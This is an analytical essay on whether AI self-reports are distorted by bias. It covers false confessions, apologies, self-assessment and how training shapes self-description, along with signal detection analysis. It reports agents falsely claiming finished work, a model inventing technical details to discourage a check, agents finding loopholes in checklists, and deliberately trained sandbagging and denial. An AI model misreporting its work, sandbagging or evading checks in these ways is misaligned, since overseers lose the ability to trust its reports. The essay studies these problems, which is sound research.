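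Accepting blame here isn't necessarily irrational, because a colleague may see something the agent can't, and real accusations are often correct. All the accusations in this benchmark were false, so the confession rates don't show how well agents tell false accusations from true ones. An agent that denied everything would get a perfect score on this measure. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't seem to have denied blame automatically, since it kept the work and cited evidence for keeping it in about 86% of its runs.

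Deference explains the pattern better than a wish to protect a reputation does. A system that wanted to look competent would presumably defend its recent work most strongly, but ten of the 14 models accepted blame more readily for work they had just completed and checked than for earlier work that came with saved evidence. The four weakest models did the opposite. The wish to please a person can't be the whole explanation, because accusations were especially effective when they were part of the project's background files. Agents accepted the blame and made the damaging change in 39.7% of those runs, perhaps because they treated the accusation as an instruction.

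The agents made fewer false admissions under a rule that required new, checkable evidence in the workspace before they could undo work they had already verified. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs, the share of runs in which the agent accepted at least some blame fell from 39.4% to 17.3%. The rule gave the agents no new information about the disputed work, so many of the original admissions depended on how much proof the agents required.

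### Apologies that admit nothing

A model's reply may include an apology and still maintain the original answer, so counting every apology as a confession would greatly overstate how often models admit mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 32.7% of replies to a user's disagreement contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still maintained the original claim. Replies without an apology maintained it only slightly more often (68.1%).

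The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. The paper interprets apology mainly as a way of smoothing over the disagreement. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives examples that suggest a trained habit, including a stock apology that could follow any error. In another, a chatbot apologised for perpetuating a stereotype after a user only implied that it might be biased.

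Some admissions of error do depend on whether the model internally treats its answer as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested whether models that had answered a question incorrectly would retract the answer when made to continue writing. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model treated a statement as true. The probes couldn't tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but they were much better at predicting which answers it would retract. When the researchers altered the internal activity so that the model treated its answer as false, it retracted far more often.

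Random error alone wouldn't produce this result. But a model's internal "belief" can be wrong, so the model could sincerely reject a correct answer it gave. In the terms used for motivated misreporting, it would be following its own information, but that information would be wrong.

### Underrating abilities

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, models underestimated their own exam accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, but overestimated it by 7 points after seeing the exact questions. Consistent modesty should have lowered both estimates. An outdated default assumption about AI's abilities explains the first estimate more easily. It also fits the models' estimate for AI agents in general, which was even lower, at 15 points too low.

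Other research has mostly found overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python coding tasks, asking each model to estimate its chance of solving a task before trying it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they can't answer. The low exam estimates are therefore an exception worth explaining, and weak evidence that models generally underclaim.

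A model could also underrate itself without any motive if it is told that it failed when it succeeded. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models assess themselves when their feedback is unreliable. The models could accurately repeat performance figures that the researchers supplied, but they struggled to form trustworthy assessments from their experience in the conversation.

Some models deny having an ability that they use. In an earlier experiment reviewed by Cooney and colleagues, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, while denying that it could decode them. Its developers had trained it to do this. The denial may have been a reflex rather than a lie because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, the model may have learned which replies go with which strings without representing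 the decoded instruction.

### Deliberate understatement

A model could also understate its ability on purpose, for instance to avoid being restricted or helping with something harmful. Cooney and colleagues built an artificial example, the Maths Sandbagger, by training a model to make plausible mistakes on maths questions in English, perform normally in other languages, and deny all of this when asked. The model looked worse at maths than it was, though its denials also made it look more honest. On unfamiliar maths problems, its written reasoning mentioned underperforming 94% of the time on average.

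This example shows that deliberate understatement is possible, but not how often it occurs in models without such training. Even models trained to sandbag may not represent their behaviour as sandbagging. Cooney and colleagues quote the developers of another set of such models, who wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Faulty answer keys can also make correct answers look like lies. One dataset collects questions about dangerous knowledge that a model answers correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when it sounds harmful, which may mean the model is hiding what it knows. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama-3.3-70B portion, and it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. The checker may have been wrong in some cases, but some of the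 supposed lies may be correct answers that the dataset marks as wrong.

### Flattering to whom?

The equation for self-reports treats the better-sounding direction, s, as a fixed property of the behaviour, but in a conversation s can also depend on who is asking. For example, a model might know that it makes a certain coding mistake 20% of the time, but shift its answers by 15 percentage points towards what the listener would like to hear. It might then report a rate of 5% to a hopeful customer and 35% to an angry user who is sure that the model is careless. The two errors average to zero, even though desirability shifted both answers.

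The changed answers fit this pattern, and so do the apologies, which became more common as users pushed harder. A model whose training rewarded agreement may favor "you're right, I made a mistake" even though that answer describes a failure.

A disclaimer can likewise make a model look less knowledgeable to a user but more compliant to a developer who has set a rule. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model reasoned that it knew the gender but should deny it, then replied that it had no information. Similarly, to create the Maths Sandbagger's training data, researchers used instructions to admit the underperformance to anyone who asked in Spanish, because such users were supposedly trustworthy. Researchers designed both behaviours, so these examples illustrate how a model's self-reports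 can depend on the audience but don't show how common this is.

### What unflattering errors count against

A single unflattering error disproves the claim that every error is flattering, but it is weak evidence about the average error. If a model's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 points in the flattering direction and a standard deviation of 20 points, about 31% of them will still be unflattering.

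An unflattering average doesn't rule out a desirability shift either. In the exam estimates, a default that was 15 points too low combined with a 7-point shift in the model's own favour would give the observed error of −8. The model would then underrate itself while still favouring itself over AI agents in general.

Unflattering errors are much stronger evidence against the idea that models protect a fixed public image than against motivated misreporting in general. A model protecting its image would have no reason to claim a hidden objective or disown code it had just checked. A false confession could still be motivated, because it may have been the rewarded answer. An error that nobody would welcome, such as the coding agent's report of 14 unfinished jobs when there were only 10, is better evidence of a plain mistake.

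## Can training produce flattering answers without a motive?

A model can learn to describe itself favourably even if it never had the correct answer to hide. It may absorb a favourable picture of AI assistants from the text it learns to predict. Post-training may teach it a particular way to talk about itself. Graders who can't check its work may also give higher scores to reports that sound successful. Researchers disagree about whether a bias produced by reward counts as a motive, and the answer affects what we can infer about a system that misreports itself.

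### What an AI assistant is supposed to be like

A base model needs some idea of how chatbots behave to continue a news story about one. According to the Persona Selection Model, a theory that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds on, the base model learns in this way to simulate many characters, or personas, each with its own traits and values. When a user later asks the finished assistant how it behaves, it can answer with what it learned about chatbot characters, without comparing the answer with its own behavior.

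The training text's picture of AI is mostly favourable, but not entirely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that real examples of chatbots in the training text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while experts who write about them dwell on how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules. Writing about future superintelligent AI is mostly about danger. The paper also cites Anthropic research which found that when someone asked a model about itself, one of the most active internal patterns represented an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. A default answer drawn from the training text could flatter a model on everyday conduct and make it look sinister on other subjects. That may be why Llama-3.3-70B, which denied ever abandoning a correct answer, also said that it had a hidden objective.

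*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that text about AI affects the choices made by models trained on it. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on different mixtures of text. In some mixtures they filtered out discussion of AI, and in others they added artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They then told each model that it was an artificial intelligence and asked it to choose between actions. Adding documents in which AI behaved well improved the choices, even on questions the documents didn't cover, and worked much better than filtering.

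The paper describes this as a self-fulfilling effect, in which models learn what to expect of an AI and then act accordingly. If that is right, a favourable picture can become partly true, because the training text changes the model's behaviour as well as its report. The flattering error grows only if the report improves more than the behaviour. For example, if the added documents lower the rate a model reports for some failing from 20% to 5%, and the true rate from 40% to 30%, the model behaves better but its error grows from −20 to −25 points. The experiment can't show which of the two moves more, because choosing an action from a list is closer to describing what an AI would do than to doing it.

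Blandfort and Pawar found that models were too favourable about AI agents in general and denied misuse by competitors' models as well as their own. Both findings fit well with a shared picture of AI assistants. Such a picture doesn't easily explain why models gave rates a further 15 points lower for themselves. For training to produce that gap, something in it would have to affect the answers a model gives as "I" more than its descriptions of other assistants.

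### Learning how to talk about itself

Post-training is a likely source of flattering answers, because it includes many examples of an assistant speaking in the first person. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training changes models' descriptions of their inner lives. They argue that it has two separate effects: it gives models a warm way of describing themselves, and it suppresses claims that developers consider unsafe, such as claims to be in distress.

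Their questionnaire has 48 statements, and the model rates its agreement with each one in a separate conversation. Half of the statements concern a pleasant inner life, such as "Even little things can make me happy" and "I genuinely like the people I deal with". The other half concern distress, loss of control, faults and dubious ambitions, such as "I am tense", "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Four statements in each half are worded to mean the opposite, so the researchers reverse their scores. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and average each half, which gives every model one score for describing itself warmly and another for claiming distress or flaws. Each model also answers the questionnaire a second time while simulating a typical human.

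The researchers derived these two scales from models' answers rather than taking them from human psychology. In an earlier study, Plisiecki and others had given 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that the models differed mainly in how far they presented themselves as having experiences. They named this dimension the Pinocchio Axis. A second look at the data suggested that it was two dimensions, and newly written statements confirmed the split. The scales are fairly reliable. When 41 models answered three versions of the questionnaire with no sentences in common, scores on the same scale had an average correlation of .84 across versions, compared with .27 for scores on different scales.

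The main test used 206 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from 11 organisations. In 67 cases, the researchers could compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Warm self-description rose in 62 of these pairs. The average rise was 0.20, or about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the average was positive for every organisation. Self-reports of distress or flaws rose by only 0.04 on average, and changes in individual pairs ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. The table covers all 183 models that gave enough usable answers, including those not in a pair.

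| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm self-description (median) | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Willingness to claim distress or flaws (median) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Extra willingness when simulating a person (median) | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Correlation between model size and willingness to claim distress or flaws | +.11 | −.42 |

If post-training simply taught models to say flattering things, the second row should have fallen, and for some large models it did. The largest drop, from 0.47 to 0.08, was between two versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Among post-trained models, larger ones generally claimed distress or flaws less readily, whereas size made little difference among base models. Newer training methods probably don't explain this, because the pattern also appeared in 11 of 14 sets of post-trained models, each containing different sizes from one series and generation. Plisiecki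 and colleagues suggest that developers may set stricter limits for their most capable models. But they noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, and they want it confirmed in new models.

Some of the changes may reflect a greater tendency to agree with any statement. After post-training, models agreed more with the statements about distress and faults, but also with the contrary statements about staying calm and following rules. A general increase in agreement would raise the distress and warmth scores by the same amount, because each scale has 20 statements pointing one way and four pointing the other. The distress score, which measures willingness to claim distress or flaws, rose by only 0.04. Greater agreement therefore can't explain much of the 0.20 rise in warmth unless post-training also pushed the distress score down. According to the theory, it did, so we can't rule out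 agreement as a major cause of the rise in warmth. The test format also changed, as base models could only output a number on the scale, while assistants answered freely in their usual chat format.

The study also examined versions of the OLMo models from intermediate stages of post-training, which their developer publishes. The large changes in willingness to claim distress or flaws came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, refined these changes without reversing them. A model may therefore deny having faults mainly because it learned from examples of assistants that deny them. Plisiecki and colleagues compare this to impression management in people, except that whoever prepares the training data manages the impression on the model's behalf.

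Some of the reluctance was there before post-training. Base models agreed more with the statements about distress and flaws when simulating a typical human than when answering directly, by 0.09 on average. The direct prompt tells the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire and doesn't mention AI, so a base model might answer as a human respondent would, and people tend to rate themselves above the typical person. The difference therefore needn't mean that base models had an unusually flattering picture of AI.

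Post-training didn't widen this gap for models in general, but it strengthened the gap's negative correlation with willingness to claim distress or flaws, which was −.86 in post-trained models and −.45 in base models. Part of this correlation is arithmetical, because the same answers are used to calculate both measures. The scores themselves are easier to interpret. Among the 41 models in the earlier test, the quarter least willing to claim distress or flaws scored 0.19 on the distress statements when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a human, so they could readily produce such answers but seldom gave them about themselves.

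The study is good evidence that post-training shapes what models say about themselves, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong, because the questionnaire has no known correct answers to compare them with. The researchers didn't measure whether a model that denied being lazy cut corners in its work, and it isn't clear what they could have measured to check whether a model "genuinely" likes people. Some denials may also be correct. For example, a model has no heart, so it should disagree with the statement "My heart pounds or races", even if it would readily agree when answering for a person.

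### When graders can't check the work

The people or programs that score an AI's reports on completed work in training may not know whether those reports are accurate. Ryan Greenblatt thinks this has left current AI agents with a general tendency to make their work look successful. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and describes what he saw while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects.

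In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while waiting for another to finish. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it did no testing. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and told him the task was done, although the output showed that the script had failed. He almost never saw an agent say that it might have done a poor job.

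Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes the general argument that training can reward one strategy more than another only if the grader can tell their results apart. If finished work and work that only looks finished get the same score, the second has the advantage because it usually takes less effort.

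Honest reports score higher than false ones only if the grader catches false reports often enough. Suppose a job is unfinished and an honest report of this earns 0.4 points. A report of success earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and nothing if the grader finds the gap. If the grader finds the gap with probability q, the false report earns 1 − q points on average, which is more than the honest report earns whenever q is below 0.6. If the grader also deducts a point for each false report it discovers, the average falls to 1 − 2q, and the false report scores higher only when q is below 0.3. Advani's finding that confident closing language sways judges suggests q can be quite low when another model does the grading.

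This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows. One attempt might end in a false report because the model misread an error message, and another because it read the message correctly and left it out. The grader sees two reports of success and gives them the same score, so training reinforces both. A model would therefore be likely to end up reporting success whether or not it can tell if it has finished.

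In another reply to the post, a researcher described a small, deliberate reproduction of this using Word Chain, a game in which a model has to produce pairs of words that occur together in a common phrase. Models learned to score higher by emphasising how common their phrases were, even when they weren't, and usually didn't mention this tactic in their written reasoning. This is what we would expect if reward had reinforced a way of talking without any plan behind it, but it doesn't prove that the tactic was unplanned, since written reasoning can leave things out.

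When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He thinks the agent may have known this "at some level", but he isn't sure that the knowledge was available when it wrote its report. His question may have prompted the agent to review the record for the first time, and may also have suggested the answer. Greenblatt mentions that agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one, and that an agent once kept asking him where the problem was when none existed. To judge how much the admissions reveal, we would need to know how often agents wrongly say that they haven't finished their work.

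Greenblatt gives little weight to agents' explanations of their own conduct. One agent that had cited time limits that didn't exist later agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that Opus 4.5 can introspect well enough for such an explanation to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

His own explanation is that the agents have a jumble of habits that worked well in training. He describes these as "subconscious" drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation, and doesn't think they amount to a coherent deceptive goal or deliberate sabotage. This is an experienced user's judgement, based mostly on two models and on unusually hard tasks that the agents did with little supervision. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. Anthropic soon claimed improvements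 in Claude Opus 4.7, and one person who replied to him had noticed some. But when Smyth and colleagues tested later models, including Claude Opus 5, they still found many false claims that work was complete.

Several people who replied to Greenblatt accepted his observations but disagreed about how deliberate the behaviour was. An AI company employee, whom others in the discussion call Sam, thought it came from learned heuristics rather than strategy, and pointed out that current models generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Another person gave a counterexample involving Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. When a user asked why a subtask was taking so long, the model, which had never started it, invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. Sam answered that the examples came from various versions of the model, and that Anthropic had seen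 no clear cases of active concealment in the final one. Greenblatt largely agreed with Sam, though he suspected that some of what Opus did to make its mistakes less visible was "partially intentional".

A more sceptical reply argued that explaining the behaviour by subconscious drives understates the problem, and that everything Greenblatt described is consistent with AI systems trying as hard as they can to do whatever training would have rewarded.

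### Is a rewarded bias a motive or a default?

An agent that learned to say "done" because that answer earned points could be giving either a motivated misreport or a default answer. The better description depends partly on what we expect a motive to explain.

One reason to call the bias a motive is that the agent would probably answer differently if graders had given honest admissions the same score as claims of success. The behaviour also adapts to obstacles. When Greenblatt made agents go through a checklist before stopping, they found loopholes in it, and he had to close them one by one. The agents tended to skip parts of a task where it wasn't obvious whether they had finished. They dismissed complaints from AI reviewers but responded to even slight hints from a human user. If a person did all this, we would think they wanted to finish early and still look competent.

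The argument for calling a flattering answer a default is that we can't infer what a system is doing now from how a trait arose. Many harmless hoverflies have yellow and black stripes because predators mistook their ancestors for wasps, but the flies have no motive for looking that way. An agent may likewise end its report with "all tasks complete" because high-scoring reports in training ended that way. It needn't expect the phrase to achieve anything. The loopholes could come from several separate habits that each once raised the score, rather than from one goal.

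The admissions may favour this second view less than they seem to. An agent that wanted to appear successful should deny the gap when someone asks about it, but a system that always did what training would have rewarded could also oversell its work in the report and then admit the gap when asked. Training may have rewarded honest answers to direct questions more than denials, since a user who asks is likely to check.

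Much of the dispute disappears if we consider the training and the conversation separately. Reward can explain why a model has a bias even if the model isn't responding to any expected reward when it answers. For the model to have a motive in the ordinary sense, its answer would have to depend on what it expects the answer to achieve. The warm self-descriptions that Plisiecki and colleagues measured look more like defaults, especially if models learned them by imitation. The Mythos example looks more like a motive, because the model discouraged the one check that would have exposed it. Greenblatt's agents fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell exactly where from his anecdotes.

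Whether we call the cause a "motive" matters most when a system never represents the truth it misstates. For example, a model with no information about how often it gives in to users can't have a motive, in the ordinary sense, to hide the true rate.

If we call every rewarded bias a motive, the model's answer may still count as motivated, but that would not show that the model knows more than it reports. The two views also differ on what should happen when the model gets the missing information. A default answer should change, whereas a bias towards good news should persist.

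Wei Dai, who also replied to Greenblatt, worries about "innocent" mistakes by AI systems that try hard but aren't good enough at the task. Such a system could produce work that looks right both to people and to itself. Its reports would be too favourable without any motive, and he thinks this could be the more serious safety problem because it would be harder to notice.

Training might even be why a system lacks the information. Greenblatt has the impression, though he is less confident of it, that agents are reluctant to run tests that could reveal flaws in their work, and that they prefer narrow tests they expect to pass to trying out the whole program. If failed tests tended to come with low scores in training, agents could have learned to avoid tests that might fail. The final report might then match everything the agent found, because the incentive had already affected what it checked.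 Rewarding honest reports wouldn't be enough to fix this, since the agent could truthfully say that all its tests had passed.

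## What can error statistics separate, and what can they not?

Error statistics can show whether a system's reports change with the facts and in which direction they tend to err. They can't always show why, because a mistaken default and a preference for the better-sounding answer can produce the same errors.

### Two explanations for the same answers

The three models that show a harmful behaviour at true rates of 5%, 20% and 50% could each report 10% without having any information about themselves. They may be reporting their estimate for AI assistants in general, which is 10%. Or that estimate may be 25%, and they subtract 15 points because a lower number looks better.

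| | Mistaken default, no shift | Default lowered by a desirability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10% | 25% |
| Shift | 0 points | −15 points |
| Reports | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Errors in points | +5, −10, −40 | +5, −10, −40 |
| Mean error | −15 | −15 |
| Slope of error on truth | −1 | −1 |

The two cases would need different remedies. The true rates average 25%, so models with a default of 25% are already right about the average and would need an incentive to report it. Models with a default of 10% already report what they believe, but would need more accurate information about AI assistants.

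In the error model, a system with no access reports the default minus the shift when the behaviour is harmful. The answer gives only the difference, so a default of 40% and a shift of 30 points would fit a reported 10% as well as any other pair 10 points apart. Testing a thousand more models, or asking each one a thousand times, would measure the 10% more precisely but wouldn't separate the default from the shift.

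Partial access doesn't solve the problem. If we plot the reports against the true values, we get a straight line with a slope of λ that starts at a height of (1 − λ)μ − δ. The slope and starting height aren't enough to determine all three unknowns, which are the access λ, the default μ and the shift δ. Suppose the models report 5%, 12.5% and 27.5%, and the line has a slope of 0.5 and starts at 2.5%. This fits a default of 5% with no shift, a default of 25% with a shift of 10 points, or a default of 35% with a shift of 15 points. The default drops out only when access is complete, and then the starting height gives the shift.

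We can infer even less from a flat answer of 0%. Since a rate can't go below zero, the answer fits a default of 0% with a downward shift of any size, or a default of 25% with a downward shift of at least 25 points. Every model on PropensityBench denied ever using the forbidden tool, so we can't estimate the shift from the average error of −42 points. Researchers need a comparison for which the explanations predict different results.

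### Do the reports follow the truth?

When the error is regressed on the true value, the slope separates a fixed answer (near −1) from answers that rise with the true value (near 0). But in the error model, a system that knows the truth and denies everything also has a slope near −1, and a default answer that varies with the question can give a slope near 0.

Researchers can partly deal with a varying default by removing what other models' behaviour predicts. Blandfort and Pawar did this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities agree after subtracting what a third predicts about each. For direct self-reports the partial correlation was +0.04 (interval −0.06 to +0.14), so the self-reports added nothing detectable to what other models' behaviour predicted. When models saw the exact test questions, it rose to +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20), and it was positive in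 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. Most of this positive correlation came from the discrimination and sycophancy tests.

That small positive result doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model might interpret the questions differently from the comparison models and so predict the behaviour of AI assistants better than the average of their predictions does. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat a positive partial correlation as necessary for self-knowledge but not sufficient. A result of zero doesn't prove ignorance either, since a system that always denied misconduct would score zero however much it knew.

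### Do the errors change direction with the behaviour?

Comparing a model's reports of harmful, good and neutral behaviours rules out a general tendency to give low numbers, because a model with that tendency would understate its successes as well as its failings.

But a default can look like a desirability shift here. In the earlier example, a fully informed model with a 15-point shift reported 5% for a harmful behaviour, 75% for a creditable one and 40% for a neutral one. A model with no information about itself and no desirability shift would give the same three answers if its training text described assistants behaving in these ways at those rates. Such a default is quite plausible, because some of the text describes how assistants ought to behave.

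A finer version of the test would have people rate how bad each behaviour looks, then check whether the error grows with the rating. In Blandfort and Pawar's results, models understated lying, misuse of tools, and blackmail and similar acts by 33 to 42 points on average, but giving in to a user by only 8 and reward hacking by 2. This looks like a shift that grows with the seriousness of the misconduct, but two other factors could contribute to the pattern. A report can't understate a rate by more than the rate itself, so common behaviours can be understated by more than rare ones. Training text probably also condemns blackmail more strongly than it condemns agreeing with a user, which would make the default answer lower for blackmail.

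Researchers must also decide in advance which answer is flattering. If they decide after seeing the errors, they can find a flattering reading of almost any error, since even admitting a fault can please a suspicious user.

### Does the model answer differently about AI in general?

Asking the same question about AI agents in general can separate the two explanations of the flat 10%. If models have a mistaken default of 10%, they should answer 10% here too. If they take 15 points off a default of 25% when asked about themselves, they should answer 25% here, provided that desirability doesn't also shift their answers about other systems. The difference between a model's answers about itself and about AI agents in general then estimates the desirability shift. The 15-point gap that Blandfort and Pawar measured would be one such estimate.

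The calculation assumes that a model uses the same default for itself and for other systems. Training may have given it a separate default for itself, for instance through examples in which an assistant describes itself as careful. The model would then sincerely believe one thing about itself and another about AI agents. Flattering bias may also affect its answer about AI agents in general if unfavourable statements about any AI sound bad.

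| Explanation | Answer about itself | Answer about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| One default of 25%; a 15-point shift for itself only | 10% | 25% |
| One default of 30%; a 20-point shift for itself and 5 points for AI agents in general | 10% | 25% |
| Separate defaults of 10% and 25%; no shift | 10% | 25% |

In the middle row, the gap of 15 points underestimates the shift of 20. In the bottom row, it measures no shift at all.

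Blandfort and Pawar have some evidence that the answer about "you" isn't just the answer about AI agents with a fixed number of points taken off. Subtracting a constant would have left rankings unchanged, apart from ties at 0%, but models ranked the individual test items differently under the two questions and, to a lesser degree, the conditions too. A shift that varies with the situation could explain this, and so could a separate default answer. If there is a separate default, it may not be specific to the model itself, because the models also denied misuse when the question named a competitor's system.

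### What about systems that are better than the default?

A model that reports a default failure rate above zero will overstate its failings if its true rate is below that default, whereas a model that knows its true rate and lowers it to look good will never overstate them. Researchers can therefore check whether models that behave better than the default overstate or understate their failings. If these models understate them, a fixed default alone can't be the explanation.

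Evaluators need enough trials to tell which models misbehave. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time must be tested 29 times before its chance of a clean record falls below 5%.

Unflattering errors among the best systems rule out flattery by a fully informed system, but not flattery by an uninformed one. In the example of the flat 10%, the model with a true rate of 5% overstates its failing by 5 points whether the 10% is a plain default or a default of 25% that desirability has lowered. More generally, the error for a harmful behaviour changes sign where the true rate equals:

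μ − δ/(1 − λ)

With access of 0.5, this point is at 10% if the default is 10% and there is no shift, or if the default is 20% and there is a downward shift of 5 percentage points. In both cases, the reported rate is 5% plus half of the true rate, so the reports are identical.

The test also fails when the default answer is 0%, because no system's true rate can be lower. It would work best for common, minor failings, where a model is likely to give an answer well above zero.

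### Sensitivity and the lean towards "done"

When an agent reports only "done" or "not done", its reports need a different analysis. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the agent's sensitivity from its response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the agent's evidence distinguishes finished tasks from unfinished ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the agent requires before it reports "done".

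The theory treats every task as leaving the agent with some amount of evidence that it has finished. Finished tasks produce more evidence on average than unfinished ones, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The theory usually assumes that each group follows a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures sensitivity. When d′ is 0, the agent can't tell the groups apart.

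Suppose an agent says "done" on 95% of finished tasks and 80% of unfinished ones. On a bell curve, 95% of cases lie above a point 1.64 standard deviations below the average, so the criterion is that far below the average for finished tasks. By the same reasoning, the 80% rate puts the criterion 0.84 standard deviations below the average for unfinished tasks. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore about 0.80 standard deviations.

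A neutral criterion would lie halfway between the averages. This agent's criterion is 1.24 standard deviations lower, a strong lean towards "done". With the criterion at the halfway point, the agent would report "done" on about 66% of finished tasks and 34% of unfinished ones. The agent therefore has some ability to recognise unfinished work, but its lean towards "done" hides most of that ability.

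The figures for real agents differ in the same two ways. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested claimed success in 92% of the tasks it solved and 90% of those it failed, which gives a d′ of only about 0.12. Even with a neutral criterion, its reports would be little better than guessing.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, measured the two parts separately in a game. Each of 11 models could answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate, and the aim was for the pair to get as many right as possible. Eight models beat their usual accuracy on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Most models seemed unable to tell which facts they knew.

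Much of the problem was the criterion. Grok-3 handed over far too many questions, and GPT-4.1 handed over too few. Grok-3's choices still correlated with whether it had answered the questions correctly in an earlier test. This held for all four sets of questions, even after the researchers allowed for some surface cues to difficulty. The highest correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was 0.32, so the models had some self-knowledge, but it was limited, and cues that the researchers didn't allow for may explain part of the correlation.

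Correlation still depends partly on the criterion, though. If half of the tasks are finished, the correlation between report and outcome is about 0.23 for the agent that says "done" on 95% of finished tasks and 80% of unfinished ones. With a neutral criterion and the same d′, it would be 0.31.

### Why a lean doesn't reveal its cause

A low criterion may reflect a high rate of success. If most tasks succeed, an agent needs strong evidence of failure before "not done" becomes the better guess. With a d′ of 0.80, the criterion in the example gives the fewest errors for an agent that finishes about 73% of its tasks, so such an agent could arrive at it with no preference for good news.

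An agent that finishes half of its tasks could reach the same criterion if its training deducted about 2.7 times as many points for wrongly reporting failure as for wrongly claiming success. The two causes can also combine. If an agent expected to finish 58% of its tasks, training would need to deduct only twice as many points for wrongly reporting failure as for wrongly claiming success. All of these agents would say "done" on 95% of finished tasks and 80% of unfinished ones.

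The criterion might even be neutral. If an agent runs only the tests it is likely to pass, every task will look more successful than it is. Adding 1.24 standard deviations to all the evidence has exactly the same effect on the answers as lowering the criterion by that amount.

If we know how often a model succeeds, we can at least rule out an accurate expectation of success as the full explanation for its reports. In the simulated house, Claude Sonnet 4 reported as done 96% of the goals it reached and at least 87% of those it missed. If we count silence as "not done", d′ is at most 0.63. To choose such a lenient criterion just to avoid errors, the model would have had to expect to succeed somewhere between 50% and 72% of the time, but it reached 18% of its goals. Either its expectation was far too high or something else favoured "done", such as past rewards or misleading evidence, and the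 error rates can't distinguish these explanations.

### A similar dispute about people

Social psychologists ran into the same difficulty when they studied the self-serving bias, people's tendency to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on luck or circumstances. In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975), Miller and Ross argued that there was only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, that people want to protect their self-esteem. They found some evidence that people take extra credit for success, but very little that they avoid blame for failure.

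They also argued that taking credit might not need a motive. People usually expect to succeed, and *Relocating Motivational Effects* (Anderson and Slusher, 1986) explains that they are more likely to credit themselves with a result they expected. Improving results also seem to follow from a person's efforts, while constant failure seems unrelated to them. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of a boy who asks a girl for a date and gets turned down. He tries again with a new haircut and flowers, and she still refuses. He may reasonably conclude that the cause lies outside him, since nothing he changes makes a difference.

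The expectation of success works like a favourable default in the error model. It can produce a flattering explanation even if the person does not want to be flattered.

Tetlock and Levi reviewed the dispute in *Attribution Bias: On the Inconclusiveness of the Cognition–Motivation Debate* (1982). According to Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the trouble was that psychologists could construct both cognitive and motivational explanations for any experiment. A wish for approval can explain both boasting and modesty. Shepperd and colleagues cite a study in which people claimed more credit for their group's success in private than when the group would see their claims. Explanations based on expectations can also fit either result if nobody measures the expectations. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, say that the debate ended in an "uneasy armistice".

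Experiments in the late 1970s had already given some support to the role of expectations. Early studies had found a stronger self-serving bias in men than in women, but they included tasks such as darts, at which men probably expected to do well. On tasks at which women expected to excel and men didn't, women showed the stronger bias. People who expect to do badly show less of the bias and sometimes reverse it. This is what we would expect if people were giving a default answer, although Shepperd and colleagues add that people with negative views of themselves generally show a weaker bias rather than a reversed one.

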